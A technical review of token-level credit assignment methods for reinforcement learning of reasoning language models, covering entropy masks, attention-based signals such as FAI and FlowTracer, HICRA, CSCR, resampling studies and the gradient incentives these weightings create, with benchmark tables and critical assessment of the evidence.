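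The length of MCPO's answers fits this hypothesis. Liu and colleagues trained MiniCPM5-2B-Base five times on different sets of problems. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 29.4% with plain GRPO to 35.95% with MCPO, a gain of 6.55 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.0). Average answer length rose from 1,208 tokens to 3,275. On Qwen3-4B-Base, with three runs, answers were more than twice as long and accuracy rose by 4.75 points, but the accuracy gain was not statistically significant in a t-test. Most of the improvement came on problems that plain GRPO solved some of the time. Accuracy hardly changed on problems that it solved in more than three quarters of attempts.

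Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. Two of the five MiniCPM baselines gave very short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens, and MCPO's two largest gains came against these. Across all ten MiniCPM runs, accuracy correlated with answer length at 0.87. The runs also lasted only 200 steps and updated a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model.

No one has tested whether the margin is a better signal than entropy. Liu and colleagues compared MCPO only with plain GRPO, not with the entropy-based method from which they took its weighting rule. They also didn't test a version with random scores, so their results don't show that it matters which tokens receive the credit.

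Both signals also ignore which token the software drew. At the position with a 0.9 favourite, drawing one of the 1,000 unlikely tokens leads to an update about ten times as large as drawing the favourite, for the same advantage. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) argues that neither entropy nor the probability of the drawn token is enough by itself to identify useful tokens, and proposes an index that combines them. Even a combined index cannot detect whether the alternatives differ in meaning. If "so" and "thus" are about equally likely, the entropy is high and the margin is small, but the argument may continue in the same way after either word.

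## Choosing tokens by their influence on later text

Some methods give more of the update to tokens that later text depends on, a property that token entropy does not measure. Most estimate this dependence from attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier text.

At every position, the model builds a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Each layer contains many attention heads. A head at position $t$ assigns a weight $A_{t,s}$ to every position $s$ up to and including $t$, and passes on a weighted average of their contents. For each $t$, a head's weights sum to 1. After "The width is 12 and the length is twice the width, so the length is", one head might give most of its weight to "12" while another gives most to the word just before. A model with 14 billion parameters can have nearly 2,000 heads.

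### How far attention reaches and what it returns to

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, analysed the attention of Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They ranked the attention heads by how far back they attend on average, then averaged the attention weights of the 30% with the shortest reach to get $\bar{A}^{loc}$ and of the 30% with the longest reach to get $\bar{A}^{glob}$.

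Windowed average attention distance (WAAD) measures how far back the short-range heads reach at position $t$:

$$\text{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s\le t} \bar{A}^{loc}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

The window $W$ is 10, so any greater distance counts as 10. If these heads give 60% of their weight to the previous token, 30% to the one before it and 10% to a token 50 places back, WAAD is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2. If they gave 20% to the previous token and 80% to tokens at least ten places back, it would be 8.2. In a set phrase such as "by the way", WAAD is high at the first word and then drops, because each remaining word follows from the one before. Its peaks therefore tend to mark the start of a phrase. The model also tends to be more uncertain at these peaks, where token entropy averages 0.36 nats, compared with 0.24 across all tokens.

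Future attention influence (FAI) is the average attention that a token at position $s$ receives from later tokens through the long-range heads:

$$\text{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}(s)|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}(s)} \bar{A}^{glob}_{t,s}$$

For training, $\mathcal{T}(s)$ is the set of positions between 10 and 100 tokens later. An FAI of 0.02 means that those positions give the token 2% of their long-range attention on average. High values tend to fall on definitions, intermediate results and decisions about how to proceed. About 53% of FAI peaks coincide with a WAAD peak or come just after one, compared with 37% expected by chance. Li, Dong and colleagues interpret this as a two-step process in which the model draws on distant text to begin a phrase, then produces a token that later positions repeatedly attend to. The rate is also above chance in Llama-3.1-8B, at 40% compared with 30%.

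To check whether high-FAI tokens affect later text, the researchers intervened on responses to 70 problems. At a chosen position, they forced the model to use each of its most likely tokens in turn and let it finish the response. They measured the overlap between the new continuation and the original by dividing the number of content words found in both by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 0.534 when they changed high-FAI positions and 0.631 when they changed low-FAI positions. In 87% of trials, the high-FAI change had the larger effect.

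The direction of this result is clear, but the gap is modest, since changing a supposedly unimportant token still altered much of the wording. The two groups of positions may also differ in entropy or in where they fall in the response, and either could affect the overlap. Because the overlap is measured in words, a rephrased argument counts as a change even if the reasoning is the same.

### Amplifying the selected tokens

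The fast attention software used in training discards the attention weights as it runs. Li, Dong and colleagues therefore keep an additional copy of the model that saves these weights from five layers in the middle third of the network. Once a response is complete, the copy can process the question and response in a single forward pass because all the tokens already exist, whereas generating the response took one pass per token. The extra pass adds 1.6 seconds to a 72-second training step for the 4B model with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and 10 seconds to a 300-second step with responses of up to 8,192.

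The training program then multiplies the advantage of selected tokens by 1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. In the earlier group of one correct response and three wrong ones, a selected token's advantage goes from 1.73 to 2.60 in the correct response and from -0.58 to -0.87 in a wrong one. One version selects the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. Another selects the tokens where WAAD changes most from one position to the next. A combined version starts from high-FAI tokens, but the model has little to learn from those that are almost entirely predictable from the preceding words. For these tokens, the combined version moves part of the extra weight back to the token that began the phrase.

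They compared these versions with amplifying random tokens and with amplifying high-entropy tokens. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. The other columns average five mathematics benchmarks, with the limit on response length in brackets:

| Tokens amplified | Countdown, 4B (%) | Maths, 4B (1K) | Maths, 8B (1K) | Maths, 4B (8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
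| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 55.0 | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Large change in WAAD | 59.9 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| High FAI | 60.4 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Combined | 63.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

The attention signals scored higher than both controls in every column. But random amplification raised the Countdown score by 2.4 points, so part of the 10.5-point gain there may depend little on which tokens received the credit. On mathematics, random amplification made almost no difference, and the combined version gained 2.1 to 3.8 points. Amplifying the 40% of tokens with the lowest FAI reduced the 8B average from 39.4 to 33.1, which is good evidence that FAI separates more useful tokens from less useful ones.

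The gain depends heavily on the settings. With the 8B model, the combined version scored 43.2 when 40% of tokens were amplified, but 40.6 at 20% and 40.2 at 60%. With the 4B model, taking attention from all layers instead of the middle ones gave a score of 35.1, worse than plain GRPO. The settings were compared on the same benchmarks used for the main results, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

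### Why entropy credit gained so little here

Amplifying high-entropy tokens added at most 0.7 points on mathematics in these experiments, whereas the entropy mask in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* added 3 to 4 points on the 14B and 32B models. This is probably partly because amplification changes the token weights much less. Multiplying the advantage of 40% of tokens by 1.5 raises their share of the total weight from 40% to 50%, while a mask that keeps 20% of tokens raises their share from 20% to 100%. The 8B model scored 40.9 when Li, Dong and colleagues trained it with entropy selection similar to the mask, compared with 40.1 with amplification and 39.4 with GRPO.

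Model size also matters. The original mask gained only half a point on an 8B model, and the attention experiments used no larger models, so the two sets of results agree fairly well where they overlap.

Response length is a less convincing explanation. The mask's largest gains came with long responses, which aren't possible with a limit of 1,024 tokens. But entropy credit also failed to help the 4B model when the limit was 8,192 tokens. No known experiment compares an entropy mask with attention-based credit on 14B or 32B models, where entropy did best.

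### Following attention to the answer

A token can receive a lot of attention from text that doesn't lead to the final answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes FlowTracer, a method that counts only the attention on a route to that answer.

The method treats the response as a network. Each token is a node, and a link runs from every token $i$ to every later token $k$, with a strength $W_{ik}$ equal to the average attention that $k$ gives to $i$. The program works backwards from the answer to calculate how strongly each token connects to it:

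$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad h = 1 \text{ for answer tokens}$$

It then rescales each link to $W'_{ik} = W_{ik}h(k)/h(i)$. This shrinks links to dead ends towards zero and makes the links out of any token sum to 1. The program then divides one unit of flow equally among the question's tokens and sends it forward along the rescaled links. No flow is lost, because the links out of each token sum to 1. A token's score depends on how much of this flow passes through it.

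For example, suppose two intermediate tokens each give 0.5 of their attention to a question token, and the answer gives 0.6 of its attention to the first and 0.1 to the second. The question token's connection to the answer is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The first intermediate token therefore receives 0.30/0.35, or 86%, of the flow, although the two would rank equally if judged only by their attention to the question token.

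FlowTracer multiplies the advantage of the 40% of tokens with the highest flow by 1.5. On the 8B model, it averaged 43.4% on mathematics with a 1,024-token limit, compared with 39.4% for GRPO, and 52.5% with an 8,192-token limit, compared with 50.3%. Dong and colleagues also report a clear lead over attention-based credit, but the scores for that baseline are the same as those of the single-signal versions above. FlowTracer's lead over the combined version, which scored 43.2%, is only 0.2 points on the 8B model. The lead is 0.1 points on Countdown and 1.3 points on the 4B model with the longer limit. This is weak evidence that tracing whole routes improves on the simpler measures, except perhaps for longer responses.

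High-flow tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names, while ordinary nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information from a clause at the delimiter that ends it, then retrieves it from there when processing later tokens. When they gave extra credit only to high-flow delimiters, the 4B model scored 38.8%, against 37.1% for GRPO and 39.4% for the full method. Extra credit for high-flow content words alone gave 37.6%. Most of the gain comes from tokens that a person reading the chain of thought would skip over. A comma may matter because of information in the model's internal representation of it, which doesn't appear in the text.

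The method is also sensitive to the amplification factor. Raising it from 1.5 to 2 lowered the 4B average from 39.4% to 33.3%, well below GRPO's, and using the flow values directly as weights lowered it to 28.7%. Dong and colleagues conclude that flow is more reliable for ranking tokens than for deciding how much credit each one should get.

### Crediting planning phrases

Hierarchy-Aware Credit Assignment (HICRA) doesn't use attention at all. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, select tokens by matching the text against a list of phrases that direct the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach" or "but the problem mentions that". They collected sequences of three to five tokens from successful solutions, had Google's Gemini 2.5 pick out those that steer the argument, and added missing ones by hand. Every token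 in a listed phrase counts as a planning token, and its advantage becomes:

$$\hat{A}^{\,HICRA}_{t} = \hat{A}_t + 0.2\,|\hat{A}_t|$$

This increases the credit for planning in a successful response by 20% and reduces the penalty for it in a failed one by 20%. The earlier advantages of 1.73 and -0.58 become 2.08 and -0.46.

The choice rests on an account of how models learn during reinforcement learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that models first become more confident in calculations and other routine steps, then use more varied planning phrases as their accuracy and response length increase. When they had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed attempts, planning and strategy errors fell more during training than other errors. They infer that planning becomes the bottleneck once a model can calculate reliably, but variety and accuracy rising together doesn't establish which causes which.

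HICRA improved the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 44.6% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 72.7% to 74.7% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already reasoned well. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it gained only half a point and did worse than GRPO on two benchmarks. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's basic skills being too weak to carry out a better plan. The main comparisons are with GRPO and an entropy regulariser. Neither tests whether the same bonus on an equal number of tokens outside the planning phrases would have worked too.

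The phrase list can also be used to check how well an entropy mask picks out decisions. More than half of the planning tokens are among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belong to planning phrases. Many of the others reflect only a choice of wording, such as "so" or "thus".

### Concentrated and diffuse attention

Attention entropy measures how widely a token's own attention is spread over earlier text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, calculate it from the average attention weights $a_{t,j}$ in one layer, and divide by the logarithm of the number of visible positions $N_t$:

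$$H^{att}_t = \frac{-\sum_j a_{t,j}\ln a_{t,j}}{\ln N_t}$$

When a token can attend to 1,000 positions, its attention entropy score is 0.10 if it divides its attention equally between two of them and 0.67 if it divides it equally among 100. Across about 98,000 tokens, the correlation between attention entropy and token entropy was only -0.19. Attention entropy describes how a token draws on earlier text, so it doesn't directly measure the token's influence on later text.

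They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO on selected fifths of the tokens. (They call tokens with concentrated attention "anchors", a word that Li, Dong and colleagues use for tokens with high FAI.) The scores average four mathematics benchmarks:

| Tokens trained | AIME (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 34.4 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 33.7 |
| 20% with the highest token entropy | 1.8 | 34.4 |
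| 20% with the most concentrated attention | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| 20% with the most diffuse attention | 4.6 | 22.1 |

Training on tokens with concentrated attention was stable, but performance peaked lower. Training on tokens with diffuse attention was volatile, and five of eight runs collapsed into very short responses, unstable lengths or degenerate reasoning. The other three runs averaged 12.3% on AIME, about twice the score of full training. This is only weak evidence that diffuse-attention tokens carry a useful signal for hard problems, because discarding the failed runs selects for good results. Li, Wu and colleagues treat those runs as a diagnostic, not a working method.

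Differences between the updates fit these outcomes. Early in training, the update from concentrated tokens pointed in a similar direction to the update from all tokens, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The update from diffuse tokens could be large, but its direction was unstable.

They then kept every token and varied the weights over time, favouring concentrated attention early in training and diffuse attention later. This raised the average to 37.2%, with gains on all four benchmarks. The reverse order reached 36.9% but scored only 3.8% on AIME, against 9.8% for the original order. Always favouring diffuse attention gave 35.8%, and always favouring concentrated attention gave 34.3%. The right tokens to emphasise may therefore change during training, and a fixed rule cannot adjust to that.

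### Giving less credit to sensitive tokens

Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR) reduces credit for tokens that several other methods would favour. In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) take a finished response and recalculate the probability of each token under two altered prompts. One states that the solution is correct and praises it lavishly, and the other states that it is wrong and condemns it. A token's sensitivity $s$ is the larger of the two absolute changes in its log-probability. It measures how strongly the token's probability responds to a claim about the result, and doesn't involve changing the token to see how later text would differ.

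The change in a token's probability under a prompt of praise or condemnation gives little indication of whether a step is right. In 400 responses, about 83% of tokens hardly changed under either prompt. Among those that changed noticeably under both, more than 91% moved in the same direction both times, whereas a correct step might be expected to become more likely after praise and less likely after condemnation. The tokens that shifted most were often words such as "Wait", "Therefore", "But" and "So", while digits and mathematical operators barely changed.

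CSCR leaves tokens with a sensitivity below 0.05 at full weight and reduces the rest:

$$w = 1 - 0.2\left(1 - e^{-10(s-0.05)}\right)$$

A token with a sensitivity of 0.15 gets a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. The program then divides each weight by the response's average weight, which shifts the removed credit to the remaining tokens.

Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.7% across five benchmarks with CSCR, compared with 49.0% with GRPO, and Qwen3-4B averaged 73.3%, compared with 71.2%. With CSCR, the smaller model's responses also grew from about 10,000 tokens to 11,500, while with GRPO they stayed at or just below 10,000.

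Giving sensitive tokens up to 20% less credit beat GRPO, and so did giving them up to 20% more, though by a smaller margin. Larger increases produced little improvement and raised the model's entropy. Reducing their credit by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse, with rewards near zero. He, Wu and Wang conclude that these tokens carry less information about the problem but keep the text coherent, so they still need credit during training.

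### Why the methods disagree

The methods all aim to direct credit to the tokens that matter, but they favour different ones:

| Method | What the signal measures | Tokens favoured | Change in credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAI | Attention from later tokens | Definitions, results, decisions | 1.5 times, in successes and failures |
| FlowTracer | Attention routes to the answer | Punctuation, symbols, variable names | 1.5 times, in successes and failures |
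| HICRA | Match with a list of phrases | Planning phrases | 1.2 times in successes, 0.8 times in failures |
| Attention entropy | Spread of a token's own attention | Concentrated early in training, diffuse later | Continuous weights |
| CSCR | Response to a claim about the result | Digits and operators | Up to 20% less for sensitive tokens, before rescaling |

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The 60 in "20 × 3 = 60" could have a high FAI, since later steps may use it constantly. An entropy mask would drop it because the model was almost certain to write it. HICRA gives it no bonus because it isn't part of a planning phrase, while CSCR would probably give it slightly more credit than average. By contrast, "Wait" is typical of the high-entropy words that the mask keeps and of the sensitive words whose credit CSCR reduces.

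A rise in accuracy can't show which of these tokens is more important. In the CSCR experiment, mild changes in opposite directions both helped. HICRA, which favours planning phrases, and CSCR, which gives less credit to many of the words in such phrases, also each gained about two points over GRPO on a 4B Qwen3 model that could already reason. Their benchmarks and training setups differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Still, a small departure from uniform credit may help for reasons other than finding the decisive tokens, such as changing how quickly the model loses entropy or how long its responses become.

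The methods also differ in how they weigh a token's importance to the answer against how much training can still change the token. Comparing benchmark scores doesn't separate the effects of these two factors.

### Testing sentences by resampling

A more direct approach is to compare continuations with and without a piece of the reasoning, as in the definition of credit given earlier. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for whole sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and chose ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect response, averaging 144 sentences.

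1. They cut the response just before a sentence and had the model continue to an answer 100 times, each time writing a new sentence at that point.
2. They cut it just after the sentence and again generated 100 continuations.
3. From the first set, they kept only the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original.
4. They measured how far apart the two distributions of final answers were, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

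A large divergence means that the model tends to reach different answers when it writes something else instead of the sentence. Sentences that set out a plan, or express doubt and backtrack, scored higher than sentences that recall facts or do calculations. The same pattern appeared in an 8B Llama model.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The model began by reasoning that each of the five digits becomes four binary digits, which would give 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell over several sentences. In the thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and that chance rose sharply.

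An older test gives the opposite ranking. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations shifted the answer most. Both results make sense. A model interrupted before it has done the calculation can't give the right answer. But once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually redo a deleted calculation if allowed to continue, so the outcome depends more on the plan.

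This accounts for part of the disagreement between the training methods. Planning phrases and uncertain positions tend to score well on the resampling test, while digits and operators would score better on the interruption test. The evidence covers only 20 responses per model, all to mathematics problems. Estimates also become unreliable when few of the new sentences differ in meaning from the original, which happens most often with calculations. A sentence can also score low because the response also reaches the same answer by an independent route.

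### What attention shows about causal influence

An attention weight measures how much one head takes from a position, but not what information it takes or whether later layers use it. Some attention is unrelated to meaning, since models often attend heavily to the first few tokens whatever they are. *Credit Where It's Due* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such biases before weighting tokens in problems with images. It gives most credit to the roughly 15% of tokens that attend most strongly to the image.

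Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with the results of resampling. They identified "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads had a rank correlation of 0.22 with its measured effect on later sentences, so attention is a weak guide to influence. A sentence's position in the response also accounts for some of the attention it receives. Planning and backtracking sentences scored high on both measures. Sentences that check earlier work received a lot of attention but had relatively little effect on the final answer.

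The receiver heads themselves seem to affect accuracy. Disabling 512 of them, about a quarter of the total, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%. The difference was small when 256 heads were disabled, with accuracy at 49% for receiver heads and 53% for other heads. These results show that the model uses receiver heads, but not that the sentences they focus on determine its answer.

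Blocking attention to particular tokens comes closer to a causal test. Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in GSM8K responses and had the model regenerate the rest. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the highest-flow tokens, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked the lowest-flow tokens. Information that the answer depends on evidently passes through the high-flow positions. But these positions are selected because the most attention passes through them, so blocking them removes more of the model's input than blocking the others. Blocking also puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training, and some of the changed answers may be due to that disruption.

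Li, Dong and colleagues use attention to locate positions that shape the rest of the response, but do not present it as a full causal account of the reasoning. Attention also doesn't show whether the influence is good or bad, because a mistaken assumption can attract as much attention as a correct one. That distinction has to come from the sign of the advantage, which applies to the whole response.

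Resampling would give a better signal than attention, but it would require about 14,400 continuations for a response of 144 sentences, even if done sentence by sentence rather than token by token. Attention requires one extra forward pass.

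## Whether the importance signal survives training that uses it

An importance signal measures the model, which changes during training. After a thousand updates, the same formula may select different tokens, or it may keep selecting the same tokens after they have stopped affecting the answer. How fast either happens depends partly on whether training only uses the signal or also gives the model an incentive to change it.

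### Weighting by a signal and rewarding it

Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, writes the weighted update for one response $o$ as:

$$g_w = \hat{A}\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t\mid q, o_{<t})$$

The reward determines $\hat{A}$, and the signal determines only the weights $w_t$. The program treats the weights as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient, so it doesn't adjust the parameters to make any weight larger or smaller.

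A developer could instead add the signal to the reward. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient of such a reward into two parts. For a signal $S(o)$ computed on a whole response, they are:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[S(o)] = \mathbb{E}\big[S(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta S(o)\big]$$

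The first part makes responses with a high signal more likely. The second changes the model's internal computation so that the same response gets a higher signal. If $S$ is the attention that tokens receive, the first part teaches the model to write text that receives more attention, and the second teaches it to attend more to text it already writes. Treating the signal as a fixed number removes the second part.

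Token weighting contains neither part. If a wrong response has a heavily attended token, the update pushes that token down harder than the others.

The entropy bonus that Cheng and colleagues add to the advantage falls in between. It raises the advantage of the token drawn at an uncertain position, but it doesn't credit the earlier tokens that led the model there, which a true reward for uncertainty would do. The entropy regulariser they also tried does use the second part of the gradient, because it is meant to raise the entropy itself.

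### One choice between two tokens

Weighting can still create an indirect incentive, depending on what the weight is computed from. The following argument considers a single position and assumes that training can adjust each option's score $z_j$ separately.

If the model draws option $k$, the derivative of its log-probability is $1-p_j$ with respect to its own score ($j=k$) and $-p_j$ with respect to any other. Let $b_j$ be the average of weight times advantage over the responses that take option $j$ at this position. Averaging the update over all draws, with learning rate $\eta$, gives:

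$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,p_j\Big(b_j - \sum_k p_k b_k\Big)$$

**Weights that depend only on the preceding text.** Token entropy is an example, since the model's distribution is settled before it draws a token. Every option then has the same weight $w$, so $b_j = w\,a_j$, where $a_j$ is the average advantage after option $j$, and:

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,w\,p_j\,(a_j - \bar{a}), \qquad \bar{a}=\sum_k p_k a_k$$

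The weight changes the size of the update but not its direction. Suppose half of a group's responses succeed, so each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of -1. In the earlier example, "so" and "but" were equally likely and led to success 80% and 20% of the time. Their average advantages are therefore 0.6 and -0.6, and the score of "so" rises by $0.30\eta$ with a weight of 1 and by $0.45\eta$ with a weight of 1.5. If the two words led to success equally often, neither score would change on average, whatever the weight.

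**Weights that depend on later text.** FAI, the average attention a token receives from later positions, can differ between two options at the same position. With two options, the formula becomes:

$$\Delta z_1 = \eta\,p_1p_2\,(b_1-b_2) = -\Delta z_2$$

Suppose the model can either name a quantity ("let $x$ be the width") or keep describing it in words, and both work equally well. Later steps refer back to the definition, so it gets a weight of 1.5, while the description gets 1. If the response is already on course to succeed with an advantage of 1.73, the score of the definition rises by $0.25\eta \times (1.5 \times 1.73 - 1 \times 1.73)$, or about $0.22\eta$. If the response is bound to fail with an advantage of -0.58, the same score falls by about $0.07\eta$. The model therefore learns to prefer one of two equally good options, and which one depends on whether the response scored above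 its group's average.

These effects partly cancel if the choice arises equally often in successes and failures, but they may not cancel completely, because the weight can depend on the result. Suppose half of the responses succeed whichever option they use, but successful responses refer back to the definition often enough to give it a weight of 1.5, while failed ones give it a weight of only 1. Then $b_1$ is 0.5 × 1.5 - 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The description has a weight of 1 in both cases, so $b_2$ is 0, and training favours the definition.

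This happens because the baseline no longer cancels out of the average gradient. Lafuente-Mercado notes that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the baseline doesn't depend on the token drawn. When the weight depends on that token, the product of the weight and the baseline does too. Ordinary GRPO already has a mild form of this problem because it divides each response's terms by the response's length. If two options are equally good, the one that leads to longer responses gets less credit per token when the response succeeds and less blame when it fails. Methods that divide weights by their average over a response, such as MCPO and CSCR, introduce a similar dependence on later text.

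Applied to the signals discussed so far, and to two that Lafuente-Mercado tests, the argument gives the following predictions, ignoring any division by length or by the average weight:

| Signal used as a weight | What it depends on | Predicted effect on equally good options |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, margin | Preceding text | None |
| Surprisal, $-\ln p$ of the drawn token | The token drawn | Towards the rarer option in good responses, away from it in bad ones |
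| Fall in entropy from one position to the next | The token drawn | Towards the option followed by more certainty in good responses, away from it in bad ones |
| FAI, attention flow | Later text | Towards the more attended option in good responses, away from it in bad ones |
| Match with a planning phrase (HICRA) | The token and its neighbours | Always towards planning phrases |

HICRA is an exception because its bonus for planning phrases, $0.2|\hat{A}|$, is never negative. Although HICRA is formally a weighting method, it acts like a reward for writing planning phrases when the options are equally good.

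The argument above may not hold in real models, because they share parameters between positions and an update at one position also changes others. No known experiment has tested whether attention-based weighting shifts a model between equally good wordings.

### Traits that spread without earning reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to measure such shifts. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to track traits through natural selection. Give each possible response a fixed trait score $s$, such as the number of quantities it defines. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. The average trait level $T$ then changes by:

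$$T_{t+1}-T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

The trait becomes more common if the responses that gain probability tend to have more of it, whether or not the trait helped them succeed. In the weighting example, training makes defining a quantity more likely when it appears in good responses, even though it doesn't improve the result. The paper applies the equation to a simulated problem with a finite number of prompts and responses, so every term can be computed exactly. The simulation changes which responses have the trait but keeps their rewards the same, which produces different trait curves with identical reward curves. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show how a trait has changed.

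This simple form of the equation holds only when a given response's trait score stays fixed. Training can change an attention score by changing how strongly the model attends to the same text, and the full Price equation has a second term for such changes. To find out whether an attention signal has shifted, an experimenter would have to measure it on both new responses and a fixed set of old ones.

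Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to identify which training pressures make a model's traits, including misaligned ones, more common.

### Training on fewer tokens without changing the average update

A method can leave out tokens without favouring any of them. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, do this to save memory and computation. Their method, NAT, includes token $t$ of response $i$ in the update with probability $c_{i,t}$ and multiplies its term by $1/c_{i,t}$ if it is included:

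$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{m_{i,t}}{c_{i,t}}\,L_{i,t}, \qquad m_{i,t}=1 \text{ with probability } c_{i,t}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $L_{i,t}$ is the token's ordinary GRPO term and $T_i$ is the length of the response. A token included a quarter of the time counts four times as much when it is included, so its average contribution is the same as in full training. This is the Horvitz-Thompson correction, and it works for any inclusion probabilities above zero.

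The forking-token mask can't satisfy this condition because it gives 80% of tokens an inclusion probability of zero, and no reweighting can restore the contribution of a token that is never included. A rule that always keeps the first half of a response fails for the same reason, and it would never train directly on final checks or answers. If a developer instead sampled uncertain tokens more often and applied the correction, the correction would cancel the extra emphasis on average. NAT approximates the ordinary update with less compute, whereas token weighting is meant to change the update.

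The correction makes updates noisier. When NAT includes each token half the time, the average squared size of a token's gradient contribution doubles. Larger gradients trigger more gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step and can slow training. Because of clipping, an unbiased gradient also doesn't guarantee the same trained model as training on every token.

Training on randomly scattered tokens saves little computation in the forward pass, since the model still has to process all the text before each one. Sang and colleagues therefore prefer to cut each response at a random point and train on the text before the cut. With Qwen3-8B, this matched the accuracy of full GRPO while using about half the tokens. It reduced peak memory by 18% and the time for forward and backward passes by 29%.

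### How training changes token entropy

An entropy weight doesn't favour either of two equally good tokens, but training on it can still change it. The change in entropy from a small change in scores is approximately:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{j\sim p}(\ln p_j,\ \Delta z_j)$$

If training raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Raising the first token's logit by 0.1 and lowering the second's by 0.1 reduces the entropy from 0.61 to about 0.57 nats.

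Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived this relationship and found that it matched the changes they measured. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, presumably because the options to which a pretrained model assigns high probability also tend to be the better ones. According to a summary of the paper that covers eleven models from four families, entropy had dropped by 73% after 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training run. By then the models had also made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

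Cui and colleagues modeled performance $R$ as a function of entropy $H$ with the formula $R = -a\,e^{H}+b$, which predicts a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. They ran these experiments without intervening to preserve entropy.

Such a fall in entropy would soon disable a mask with a fixed cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.672 nats, the mask would stop training a choice between two tokens once one of them had a probability above about 0.60, although the model would still pick the other almost 40% of the time.

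The batch-relative cut-off that Wang and colleagues use avoids this. When one position becomes more certain, another takes its place in the top 20%. If every entropy halved, the ranking and therefore the selection would stay the same. The cut-off would fall to 0.336 nats, and a two-way choice would remain selected until one option's probability reached almost 0.90.

A relative cut-off always selects the top 20% of tokens by entropy, even when the model is nearly certain about almost all of them. If the cut-off fell to 0.05 nats, the mask would include two-way choices where one option already had a probability of about 0.99. Entropy limits how much credit a token can carry, so many of the selected tokens could matter very little.

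The formulas also suggest that entropy could become a worse measure of importance during training, even without any incentive to alter it. Entropy falls where one option leads to better results, because training settles the choice, but the uncertainty can persist where the options are equally good, because the average update is zero. Over time, the tokens selected by entropy could therefore include fewer decisions that matter and more that don't, such as a choice between "so" and "thus".

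High entropy may remain a sign of importance after training for two reasons. First, the better option at an important fork often varies between problems, so the model may have good reason to stay uncertain there. Second, random variation in the updates lowers entropy at unimportant positions. When two tokens are equally likely, entropy is at its maximum for two options, so a push towards either one reduces it. Resampling from high-entropy positions before and after training would show how the balance between important and unimportant positions changes, but no known study has done this.

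### Why a mask on uncertain tokens did not use up the uncertainty

The 20% mask kept average entropy higher than training on all tokens did, although training only at uncertain positions might be expected to eliminate the uncertainty faster. The one-position argument can't explain this because it doesn't account for shared parameters. One plausible explanation is that updates to confident tokens in successful responses also make the model more confident elsewhere, and the mask removes those updates. This fits the earlier four-group experiment, where training only on low-entropy tokens in successful responses made entropy collapse.

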